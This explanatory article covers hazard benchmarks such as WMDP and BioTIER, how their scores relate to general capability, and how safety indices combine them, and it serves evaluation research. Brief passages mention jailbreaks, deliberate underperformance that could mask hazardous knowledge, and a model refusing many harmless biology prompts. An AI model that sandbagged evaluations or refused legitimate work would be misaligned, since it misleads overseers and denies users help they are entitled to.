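# AI benchmarks on which a higher score means greater risk

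## What do these benchmarks measure, and why is a higher score worse?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI models to compare them. On most benchmarks a higher score is good, because it means the model has solved more math problems or written more working code. A smaller group of benchmarks tests for abilities that people could use to do harm. Some test whether a model has knowledge or skill that would help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Others test how well a model can change people's minds. A higher score on these benchmarks means that the model could do more damage if someone misused it.

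Safety documents often report both scores that rise with safety and scores that rise with risk, and it is easy to misread one as the other. Refusal rates are the first kind. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, wrote 398 biology prompts that a model should decline when an ordinary user sends them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on these prompts and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 models declined roughly 9–12% of them, while the later Gemini 3 models declined roughly 45–54%, so the newer models give less help with such requests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, is the second kind. On its biology part, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, 76.3% for the larger Yi-34B and 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4. These rising scores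 mean that stronger models know more of what a weapon-maker would want to know.

The refusal rate is a protective metric, meaning that higher is safer. The WMDP result is a hazard score, meaning a model's result on a test of dangerous knowledge or skill, where higher means more potential for harm. A metric's polarity is the direction that counts as better, which is up for the refusal rate and down for the hazard score.

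Whether a higher score is worse depends partly on how the result is reported. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports refusals as an "answer rate", the share of forbidden requests that the model went along with, and gives 0.07 and 0.05 for two versions of the model. A lower answer rate is safer. The same results written as refusal rates would be 93% and 95%, and higher would be safer. A reader who knows the definition can convert between the two. Hazard scores are easier to misread because they look like exam marks, where higher is better. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (SpaceXAI is xAI's newer name), one list of "safety domains" includes both "bio knowledge" and refusals of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests, but a higher score is reassuring only for refusals.

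In their results tables, Li and colleagues put a down arrow beside WMDP and an up arrow beside MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge in the same four-option format, to show which direction is better. Both benchmarks include virology, though WMDP's biology part covers it at a more specialised level. A correct virology answer therefore counts as a gain on MMLU and as a hazard on WMDP. This difference rests on Li and colleagues' judgement of how far a piece of knowledge leans towards misuse, which can't be calculated from the scores. The same skill can be used for good or harm, and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* notes that a virologist with a doctorate could apply their expertise to a weapon.

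### Building WMDP

Evaluators could test directly whether a model can explain how to make a weapon by asking it and checking the reply against a correct answer. But publishing a few thousand such questions with their answers would teach readers how to make weapons. Li and colleagues therefore built a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that evaluators cannot measure directly or safely. They sorted knowledge into three levels and took their questions from the middle one.

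| Level | Biology | Computer security | What the authors do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | General biology, such as what mitochondria do | General computer security, such as what ransomware is | Want models to keep it |
| Yellow | Expert-level virology | Reverse engineering and other groundwork for finding software flaws | Test it in WMDP |
| Red | Instructions for a biological weapon | The ability to attack critical infrastructure | Keep it out of the benchmark, and hope to estimate it from yellow |

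WMDP's questions test yellow knowledge, which relates to red knowledge in three ways. Some of it is a precursor to red knowledge. Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous comes before the design of new ones, so a model that lacks knowledge of the first probably has little of the second. Some of it belongs to the same topic as red knowledge. In chemistry, a topic such as synthesis ranges from the harmless to the very dangerous, and the question writers chose items close to the boundary without crossing it. The rest concerns components. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can cover one of these without describing a working weapon. Among components that also have peaceful uses, WMDP favours those that are mainly offensive. It largely leaves out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety rules, because it is also intended as a target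 for unlearning (changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest), and there is no benefit in removing safety rules from a model.

To decide which questions to write, Li and colleagues began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of what an attacker would have to do. In the biological model, the attacker starts with an idea for an attack, repeats a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and then releases the agent. Beyond what questions on historical programmes already covered, they added nothing on the release of potential pandemic pathogens, because they judged further detail too sensitive. In the cybersecurity model, the attacker gathers information about the target, finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it, breaks in, and then keeps control. Li and colleagues put most weight on the second of these four stages. It is often the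 hardest part of an attack, and once a skilled person has packaged an exploit into a tool, people with far less skill can use it. The chemistry stages are obtaining materials, synthesis, purification and checking, transport, and deployment.

Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The work cost more than $200,000, or about $55 a question.

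Removing sensitive items took three further steps. The researchers immediately dropped any question that a subject expert thought was dangerous. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts checked each question in those subjects. Lawyers then assessed the set against United States export controls on arms and dual-use goods. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a plain-language summary from the Center for AI Safety, which led the project, reports that the excluded questions were kept as a private set. When the researchers removed a model's knowledge of the public material, it lost its knowledge of the private material too. This is some evidence that yellow knowledge is linked to the more dangerous kind and can serve as a proxy for it, at least in the models of 2024.

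The number of questions kept differs between versions of the paper. The version that Li and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024 has 3,668 (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), and those are the counts to use. Another version has 4,157, and only this larger set has a finer breakdown by topic. Of its 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 1,455 concern finding and exploiting weaknesses, the hard stage of a cyberattack, and 21 concern gathering information about a target.

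### From a question to a score

Every item has the same form as this harmless, invented one:

> Which gas makes bread dough rise as yeast feeds on sugar?
>
> A. Oxygen
> B. Nitrogen
> C. Carbon dioxide
> D. Helium

A real item would draw on much more specialised material, often from a research paper. Li and colleagues gave the model each question with no worked examples and took the letter it rated most probable, out of four, as its answer. The scoring program compares only those four letters, which is useful because it records an answer even from a model that would decline the same question in conversation. Four-option tests are also cheap, and any laboratory can run them in the same way.

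The price is that guessing earns marks. Chance level, the score that random guessing would reach, is 25% on four-option questions, so the scale really starts there. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75.

After correcting for guessing, GPT-4's 81.6% in biology corresponds to knowing about 75% of the answers, and its 51.8% in cybersecurity to knowing about 36%. Small differences between scores near 25% mean little, because chance alone can produce them. In 19 runs out of 20, pure guessing would score between about 21% and 29% on the 408 chemistry questions, and between about 23% and 27% on the 1,273 biology questions.

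The 25% expected from guessing may be too low a baseline for WMDP's biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of training data, describes a test in which three models saw only the answer options. All three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 items, or 32%, so the options alone evidently sometimes reveal the answer. A model that got those 405 items right this way and guessed at the other 868 would score about 49% without seeing the questions. That is an extreme case, since a knowledgeable model can sometimes infer a question from its options, and some of the 405 correct answers may reflect real knowledge. But a biology score of 40%, for example, is weaker evidence of hazardous knowledge than its distance from 25% suggests. *Deep Ignorance* proposes a subset of the 868 harder items, on which this shortcut does not work.

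### Why the two ends of the scale differ

Li and colleagues write that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They do not claim that a high scorer is dangerous. A high score shows only that a model has many pieces of that knowledge. Making a weapon also requires putting the pieces together in the right order, which the model may be unable to do.

The claim that a low-scoring model likely lacks dangerous knowledge rests on WMDP's breadth. The same paper criticises the private tests that laboratories ran at the time, because each covered a few specific routes to harm and a poor result on those did not rule out the others. WMDP's several thousand questions across three fields make it less likely that a model fails the test while knowing the important things. But the set of questions is fixed while threats change, and the paper warns that relying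 on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

There are further reasons to be cautious about high scores. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorised a sentence without understanding it. Choosing the right multiple-choice answer also doesn't show that a model can explain a procedure to someone who is stuck, in time and in a form they can use. The paper's first reason for caution, weak reasoning, was fair for the models of early 2024 but is less convincing now. By 2026, developers were advertising models that finish long tasks on their own, as SpaceXAI does for Grok 4.6. Anyone who dismisses a high score today because the model could not combine the pieces of knowledge would need to show that with a different test.

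Li and colleagues suggest using WMDP as a screen, which fits this asymmetry. A model that scores above some threshold would be examined more closely, for example by biosecurity experts who try to extract dangerous help from it. Running the benchmark takes much less work than such an examination, so screening helps direct the experts' time.

### From capability to risk

Between a correct answer on a test and a harmed person there is a long gap, and it helps to write it as a product:

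risk ≈ what the model can do × how much of that its safeguards release × who has access × what the other barriers let through.

Multiplication suits a rough picture because if any one factor is close to zero, so is the product, however large the others are. Nobody has measured all four factors on a common scale, so the formula cannot produce a number, but it helps keep four questions separate. A hazard score measures only part of the first factor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes capability as raising the ceiling on harm; how close anyone gets to that ceiling depends on the other factors.

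Safeguards, such as refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs, stop a model from giving out information it holds. They can change without changing the hazard score. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in spring 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. Its refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Filters in Google's interface produced none of the refusals in the first run and nearly all of them in the second. Google most likely strengthened the filters while the model's knowledge stayed the same. Refusal rates, which knowledge tests don't measure, ranged across the 52 models from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

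Protective metrics also have limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless biology prompts in the same benchmark, the lowest figure of any model, so its caution also affects legitimate users. Marshall and colleagues counted a reply as an answer whenever it contained the substance the user requested, without checking whether it was correct or complete, so they treat the result as an upper bound on the information that models disclose. The result does not measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

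A company that runs a model on its own servers can control access by giving the public a restricted version and keeping the full one for people it has vetted, such as virologists or security professionals. Li and colleagues recommend this arrangement for knowledge that defenders need as much as attackers do. For it to work, the company must verify who its customers are and what they intend, which is difficult. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run and retrain it, and the developer no longer controls access. One company's restrictions also do little to limit what people can get from another company's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 by itself answered 379 of the 398 prompts in BioTIER that models ought to refuse.

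The remaining barriers lie mostly outside the computer: obtaining materials and equipment, having the hands-on skill to use them, and avoiding notice. A common objection to WMDP is that these barriers are the bottleneck, so a test of knowledge measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues give three replies. First, laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken the physical barriers over time. Second, some knowledge helps an attacker get around those barriers directly. Third, a person who knows of a deadlier agent can aim for a deadlier attack, so the expected harm grows even if the chance of success does not. The first reply is a forecast, and the third holds only if some attackers overcome the barriers, but together the three are enough to show that knowledge contributes to the risk, though not how much.

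The replies also show that the formula is wrong to treat the four factors as independent. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describe one way the factors affect each other. Specialised software for biological design normally takes expertise to operate, which keeps out most people who might misuse it. A language model that can run the software for a user may weaken this barrier. A gain in the first factor then raises the fourth as well, and an evaluator who treats the outside barriers as fixed will underestimate the change.

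### Other tests of hazardous ability

Developers seldom rely on WMDP alone. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* discusses it alongside LAB-Bench, which tests everyday research tasks such as reading figures and designing protocols, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical troubleshooting in the laboratory. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports results for both WMDP and the virology test. Other evaluators don't use multiple choice. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models write out the steps of common laboratory procedures and used software to grade the text. They found that the models could produce relevant instructions, but say that the grader still needs checking. Agentic tests go further by having a model use tools to carry out a task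 with many steps. Marshall and colleagues mention one, ABC-Bench, in which the work includes programming laboratory robots. All of these tests concern the first factor of the product, and each comes a little closer than a multiple-choice question to what an attacker would need. Persuasion tests differ because the evaluator measures a change in what human participants believe or do.

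## How closely do hazard scores track general capability?

A general capability score summarises a model's results on many ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning in one number. If hazard scores rise and fall with that number, an analyst could often guess a model's WMDP result without running WMDP. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the correlation between the two in *Safetywashing*. They use the title word to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and they wanted to know which safety benchmarks make that easy.

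### From a table of scores to one number

The method starts with a table that has a row for each of 26 chat models (models trained further to hold a conversation and follow instructions) and a column for each of 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, school and competition mathematics, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. All 26 were open models from 2023 and the first half of 2024, ranging from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 to Falcon 180B.

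Raw scores in different columns are hard to compare. The models might range from 5% to 50% on a difficult mathematics test, but only from 75% to 85% on an easy test of common sense. The researchers therefore standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the group's average on any test.

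Principal component analysis turns the 12 columns into one. It gives each benchmark *j* a weight *w*ⱼ and adds up a model's weighted results, where *z*ᵢⱼ is the standardised result of model *i* on benchmark *j*:

capability score of model *i* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

The analysis picks the weights that spread the models out most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1 so that larger weights can't inflate the result. Ren and colleagues use the resulting weighted sum, called the first principal component, as their capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model scored lowest, at −7.56. Zero is the average of these 26 models, so the scores have no meaning outside the group.

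This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the standardised scores, which means that one number per model reproduces about 70% of the differences between models across the 12 benchmarks. If scores on the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the component would account for about a twelfth of the variance in a large group of models. Among 27 base models, which have had no chat training, it accounted for 78.3%.

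The last step compares the capability score with each safety benchmark by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models. The researchers rank the models on both measures, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and compute (when there are no ties)

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models. The result is 1 if both rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With five models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.9. Ren and colleagues write the coefficient as a percentage, so their "87.5%" is a *ρ* of 0.875 and doesn't refer to a share of models or questions.

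### The WMDP results of 2024

The researchers adjusted every safety metric so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated the correlations. For WMDP, they inverted the accuracy, so a model with more correct answers got a lower score. They also repeated the comparison using training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) instead of the capability score. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models. Some figures were published, and the researchers estimated the rest by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which are the word fragments a model reads.

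| Part of WMDP | Capability, WMDP inverted | Capability, WMDP as accuracy | Compute, WMDP inverted | Compute, WMDP as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | +87.5% | −91.1% | +91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | +81.1% | −83.0% | +83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | +86.0% | −85.7% | +85.7% |

The columns for plain accuracy follow from the inverted ones, because reversing a ranking changes only the sign of the correlation. Both versions show that the more capable models in this group answered more of the hazardous questions correctly.

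A coefficient of 0.875 among 26 models means that a model's positions in the two rankings typically differ by a little under four places. If the models were independent, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.73 to 0.95 for biology and from 0.6 to 0.9 for chemistry. But eight of them are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the differences between the three fields don't support strong conclusions.

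To show how strong these correlations are, Ren and colleagues compare them with two others. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The ordinary benchmarks in their table correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. Among chat models, MMLU correlated with the capability score at only 83.2%, even though it is one of the score's 12 components. WMDP's biology part, which is not a component, correlated more closely with the score.

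*ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, notes that WMDP's content overlaps substantially with ordinary training data, which may explain why WMDP scores follow general ability so closely. A developer doesn't have to teach a model this material on purpose, and a larger model trained on more text picks up more of it. This is consistent with the correlation between WMDP scores and compute, which doesn't depend on any other benchmark. The format probably contributes too, because many of the 12 ordinary benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and a model that is good at ruling out implausible options will score higher on all the multiple-choice tests.

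Tests of behaviour gave different results. Ren and colleagues tried three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and found that the share of failed attacks tended to fall as capability rose, with correlations between −28.4% and −42.8%. In one part of CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test, the share of safe responses from chat models tended to rise with capability, with a correlation of +40.4%. While a model's knowledge depended largely on scale, its response to a harmful request depended much more on how its developer had trained it.

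### Two readings of a strong negative correlation

Ren and colleagues take the WMDP result as good news about the benchmark. Their worry is about tests such as MT-Bench, which grades conversation and which developers have used as a measure of alignment. It correlated with capability at +78.7%, so a company could train a bigger model, report a better score and call it safety progress. On inverted WMDP the bigger model gets a worse score. To improve it, a developer has to do something about the hazardous knowledge itself, and the paper concludes that such benchmarks are generally "not prone to safetywashing". (Several of the researchers had also helped to build WMDP.)

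This is right about the trick the paper has in mind, but the protection depends on inverting the score. Plain WMDP accuracy rises with scale, as MT-Bench scores do, so a higher score can be mistaken for an improvement in a list of safety results or a composite index. Inverted WMDP has a different problem, which is that a model can score well by knowing nothing. Random guessing gets 25% of the answers right, which inverts to 75%, and a model can expect to beat that only if it knows the right answers and avoids them. A developer can therefore reach 75% by releasing a weak model without doing any safety work, and comparing two companies' models on this measure favours the less capable one.

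A less flattering reading is that WMDP is redundant, because someone who knows a model's general scores learns little more from its hazard score. Ren and colleagues make this argument against other benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that some researchers use in safety experiments. GPQA's correlation with capability was 77.7%, and they dismiss it as offering "little unique insight" beyond general capability. All three parts of WMDP were more closely correlated with capability than that. The minus sign on WMDP's correlations affects developers' incentives, but not how much a reader learns from the scores. Squaring the coefficients suggests that capability accounts for roughly 77% of the variation in the biology ranking, 66% in chemistry and 74% in cybersecurity, with some of the remainder due to chance.

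The argument that hazard scores are redundant with capability scores is strong for ranking models but weaker for estimating their actual hazard scores. The Spearman correlation could be 1 whether the 26 models' WMDP scores ranged from 26% to 30% or from 26% to 86%. Anyone deciding whether a model needs closer examination has to know which range is correct. The capability score can't show how high a model's WMDP score is, because it only places the model relative to the others in its group. Evaluators can predict a new model's WMDP score fairly well, but only after running WMDP on enough other models.

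The correlation also doesn't show whether equally capable models are equally hazardous. Some models in the 2024 group were hundreds of times larger than others, and across a range that wide, scores on almost any two tests of knowledge will correlate. A regulator more often has to compare a few models near the top, where differences in capability are small and the choice of training data may matter more.

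### What deliberate removal does

Ren and colleagues tested only ordinary releases. As far as their list shows, nobody had tried to remove hazardous knowledge from any of the models. The correlation therefore describes models whose developers left that knowledge in place, and it can change when developers try to remove it.

Unlearning research tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model without reducing its general ability. *ICCU* describes the usual test, which uses WMDP to measure the hazardous knowledge and MMLU, with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, to detect collateral damage. A successful method lowers the WMDP score and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. These methods may reduce general ability to some extent, but even a partial success gives a model a lower hazard score than other models of similar general ability.

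A few such models can greatly lower the correlation. Suppose that 26 models rank in the same order on general capability and on WMDP accuracy, so that *ρ* is 1. The developer of the most capable model then removes its hazardous knowledge, and the model drops to last place on WMDP while its general score stays the same. The correlation falls to 0.78. If the developers of the five most capable models do the same, it falls to 0.07.

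In that case, the general score would be a poor guide to hazard, because ranking models by it would make the five treated models look the most dangerous. Only the hazard score would show a difference. WMDP is therefore most useful for a model whose developer claims to have removed hazardous knowledge, and least useful for an untreated model, because evaluators could have predicted its result. Evaluators learn most from the gap between a model's hazard score and the score that its general capability would predict. A hazard score far below the prediction still needs an explanation, because refusals or deliberate underperformance could produce it just as removal could.

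### Newer models and a crowded scale

The 2024 correlations are out of date, because the strongest of those 26 models are far behind current ones, but the general factor behind the method still appears in newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) repeated the analysis on a recent set of leading models, and the first principal component held 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue (the variance it captures, counted in units of one benchmark) was 9.53. In random data, the first component's eigenvalue exceeded 1.79 only one time in twenty.

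The evidence on hazardous knowledge is less direct, since it mostly compares models by release date. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological questions. They estimated each model's knowledge with item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for the difficulty of each question. Knowledge rose within every family. They also measured how well each model resisted an automated attacker over several turns, and how usable its harmful answers were when it gave in. The rank correlations among the three measures were only 0.326 to 0.557. With 12 models, even the highest is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.9.

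SecureBio's dashboard covers more than three years of results from nine companies, and SecureBio reports that biology scores are still rising. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes the same rise across the group's biology tests. SecureBio also combines its results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method behind Epoch AI's index of general capability. These results are consistent with the relationship that Ren and colleagues found, but they are weaker evidence than a correlation, because two measures can both rise over time without moving together from one model to the next.

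WMDP has less and less room to show such a trend. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology part in 2024. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, a programming model, with three other open models, and the best of them scores less than five points above GPT-4. In September 2026, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares ran the test on JEV, an inexpensive commercial model that chooses among given options and cannot write text (*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*).

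| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| JEV | 85.2% ± 2 | 73.0% ± 4 | Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
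| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |

In biology, the margins of error of the top four models overlap. JEV is among the four, even though its entire audit of more than 19,000 queries cost only 57 cents and it scored just 37% to 62% on practical biology research tasks from LAB-Bench. A test on which JEV roughly ties with large language models no longer separates strong models from weak ones. When the auditors rotated the order of the answer options, JEV's biology accuracy varied by 1.3 points, far more than the tenth of a point between the top two models.

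A test is saturated when most models score so high that it can hardly tell them apart. Saturation is most advanced in biology. JEV got 63.4% on the cybersecurity part, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores. The evidence on chemistry is mixed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found "widespread saturation across model families and sizes" on a test of hazardous chemical knowledge, yet the chemistry scores in the table still differ by 12 points. Developers' own summaries can hide such differences. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) places Amazon's model within the 40–90% range it describes as typical of leading systems on hazardous-knowledge benchmarks, but that range is wide enough to include almost any model.

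Saturation weakens a correlation even if nothing about the underlying relationship has changed. Two models of equal capability rarely get exactly the same hazard score, because they read different training data and because chance plays a part. Among models of very unequal ability this scatter is small compared with the differences in ability. Among models that are nearly equal it is most of what remains. If the scatter stays the same while the spread in capability shrinks to a fraction *k* of what it was, a correlation *r* becomes

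*r*′ = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²).

The formula is only illustrative here because it applies to ordinary rather than rank correlations. A correlation of 0.875 falls to 0.67 when the spread is halved and to 0.41 when it is quartered. A ceiling on scores lowers the correlation further, because more capable models can then get hardly any more answers right. Ren and colleagues had this problem with MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement on which most models scored around 100%. Its correlation with capability among chat models was only 46.7%.

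A weak correlation between hazard scores and general capability among the models of 2026 could mean that developers had removed hazardous knowledge from some models while keeping them capable. It could also mean merely that every model scored near the top of the hazard scale. An evaluator would have to check the individual hazard scores to tell which, since in the first case some capable models would score far below the rest.

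Harder tests restore some of the spread between models' scores, although small differences are still difficult to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a model from the American open-model developer Reflection, with 12 other open models. Beam came eighth on a general test of molecular biology, tied for third on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern. Kimi K3 led the molecular biology test but scored below Beam on virology. These results suggest differences that a general score would miss, but Beam's first place could easily be luck, because the pathogen test has only 100 questions, the top five models were within one percentage point of each other, and all 13 scored between 48.3% and 61%.

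A correlation found in a small group of models may not hold in a larger one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests of AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless correlated with MMLU at 0.85 on their first nine models, but at only 0.16 on 20 models. The result also depended on the metric. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe records, still correlated with MMLU at 0.71 in the larger group.

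## What goes wrong when hazard scores are averaged with protective scores?

People who compare AI models for safety usually want one ranking, so they often combine several metrics into a single number, called a composite index. The simplest method is to put every metric on a scale from 0 to 100 and take the average. This works only if a higher number means safer on every scale, so they first have to subtract each hazard score from 100. The invented models below show what happens when they skip that step.

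| Invented model | Hazard score | Refusal | Truthfulness | Average, hazard as it stands | Average, hazard inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 45 | 45.0 | 58.3 |
| B | 85 | 90 | 70 | 81.7 | 58.3 |
| B after losing hazardous knowledge | 30 | 90 | 70 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| C, which guesses at the hazard questions | 25 | 60 | 40 | 41.7 | 58.3 |

Truthfulness here means the share of factual questions a model answers truthfully. In the raw average, which leaves the hazard score unchanged, B beats A by 36.7 points. Half of that lead comes from B's better behaviour and half from its greater knowledge of how to cause harm. In the corrected average, the extra knowledge exactly cancels the better behaviour, so the two models tie.

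Suppose B's developer removes enough hazardous knowledge to lower the hazard score from 85 to 30, and nothing else about the model changes. Most people would call the model safer. The corrected index rises by 18.3 points, but the raw index falls by the same amount. A developer who watched only the raw index would conclude that the removal had made the model less safe, and one who cared mainly about the ranking would leave the knowledge in.

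### How large the error is

Let *h* be a model's hazard score, *w* its weight in the index, and *R* the weighted total of all the other metrics. Then

raw index = *R* + *wh*

corrected index = *R* + *w*(100 − *h*).

If one model leads another by *r* on the other metrics and scores *d* higher on hazard, its overall lead is *r* + *wd* on the raw index and *r* − *wd* on the corrected one, where *w* is the weight of the hazard score. The wrong sign therefore shifts the gap by 2*wd*, because the raw index omits a penalty of *wd* and adds a bonus of the same size. In the example, *w* is one third and *d* is 55, so the shift is 36.7 points, which is B's whole lead.

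The two indices rank the models in opposite orders whenever *r* lies between −*wd* and *wd*. A and B are at the edge of this range, since *r* and *wd* are both 18.3. If B had refused 89% of harmful requests instead of 90%, A would rank first on the corrected index, but B would still lead by more than 36 points on the raw index.

The error also depends on *d*, which may make it hard to notice. Leading models now have similar scores on WMDP's biology part. With a weight of one third, the wrong sign would change the gaps between the top four in the previous section's table by at most about two points, and the ranking would still look plausible. The error is largest for models whose developers have done the most to reduce the hazard. If a new entry had lost most of its hazardous knowledge, *d* could easily be 50, and the index would place it more than 30 points too low relative to the others.

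### What the right sign leaves unsolved

Getting the sign right is necessary, but the corrected average has problems of its own. To see the first one, suppose that someone standardises a hazard score and a protective metric, so that each has a variance of 1 across a group of models, and that the two correlate at *ρ*. The variances of the two possible averages are

(protective + hazard) / 2: variance (1 + *ρ*) / 2

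(protective − hazard) / 2: variance (1 − *ρ*) / 2.

If *ρ* is 0.8, the raw average has a variance of 0.9 and the corrected average has a variance of 0.1. If the two scores move together only because both rise with general capability, then capability accounts for 0.8 of the 0.9, or about 89% of the variation in the raw average. A safety index built this way would mostly rank models by capability.

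Capability cancels out in the corrected average, which then measures whether a model's protections are better or worse than usual for a model with that much hazardous knowledge. This difference is useful to know but small, and random error doesn't cancel out. If chance accounts for a tenth of each score's variance, it adds 0.05 to the variance of either average, which is about 6% of the raw average's variance and half of the corrected one's. A second run of the same tests could therefore reorder the corrected ranking considerably, and stretching the scores to fill a scale from 0 to 100 would stretch the noise too.

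The assumed correlation of 0.8 is probably far too high for some protective metrics. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks tended to fall as capability rose. If a hazard score and a jailbreak test had a correlation of −0.35, for example, the variance would be 0.325 for the raw average and 0.675 for the corrected one, and the corrected average would be less noisy. Anyone building an index has to measure the correlation to know which problem to expect.

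Model C shows the second problem, which is that inverting a hazard score rewards weak models. C ties with B because it guesses at every hazard question, even though it refuses far fewer harmful requests and is much less truthful. In one sense C deserves the points. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, that GPT-5 may count as worse than GPT-2 on a safety benchmark because it can produce things, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. But readers who use the index to judge how carefully a company works would misjudge C's maker.

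An average also lets a gain on any metric make up for a loss on any other. With equal weights, ten more points for truthfulness offset ten more points of hazardous knowledge. Few people, if any, would accept a model knowing more about enhancing a pathogen because it makes fewer mistakes about history.

### How existing indices handle it

The Center for AI Safety launched a dashboard with a Risk Index in late 2025. On this index a lower score is safer. It averages six tests, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes:

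- how useful a model is in answering biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses (the refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test)
- how well it resists jailbreaks when it works as an agent
- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- how easily pressure makes it state falsehoods
- how much it deceives and exploits others in text-based scenarios
- how often it takes harmful actions in text adventure games

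On most of these tests, a higher score already means greater risk. The others need inverting, such as the jailbreak-resistance test if its raw score is the share of attacks that fail. The virology test comes closest to a hazard score, but it measures what a model provides when asked, so a low score can result from refusal as well as ignorance.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model at the time, with a score of 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the dashboard's separate text and vision rankings but came ninth on risk. Opus 4.5 was second on average in those capability rankings, so the two most capable models had very different risk results. This is some evidence that the index was not just an inverted capability ranking.

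The Risk Index's weak point is that every test counts for one sixth. A hypothetical model that answered every virology question helpfully would score the full 100 points of risk on that test, but if it averaged 20 on the other five, its Risk Index would be 33.3. That would have ranked it as the safest model of late 2025, just ahead of Opus 4.5. If two models differ by 60 points on one test, entering that test with the wrong sign would shift the gap between their Risk Index scores by 20 points, by the formula above.

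The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators, also uses these results. The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks are one of the nine indicators under "Current Harms". Seven experts read the evidence and grade each domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit. No formula combines the indicators, so nobody can forget to reverse the sign of a hazard score. A reviewer could still misread a column in which lower is safer, and outsiders couldn't trace the mistake because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. For dangerous capabilities, one indicator tracks whether a company tests for them at all, so a company earns credit for measuring the hazard and doesn't need a low hazard score.

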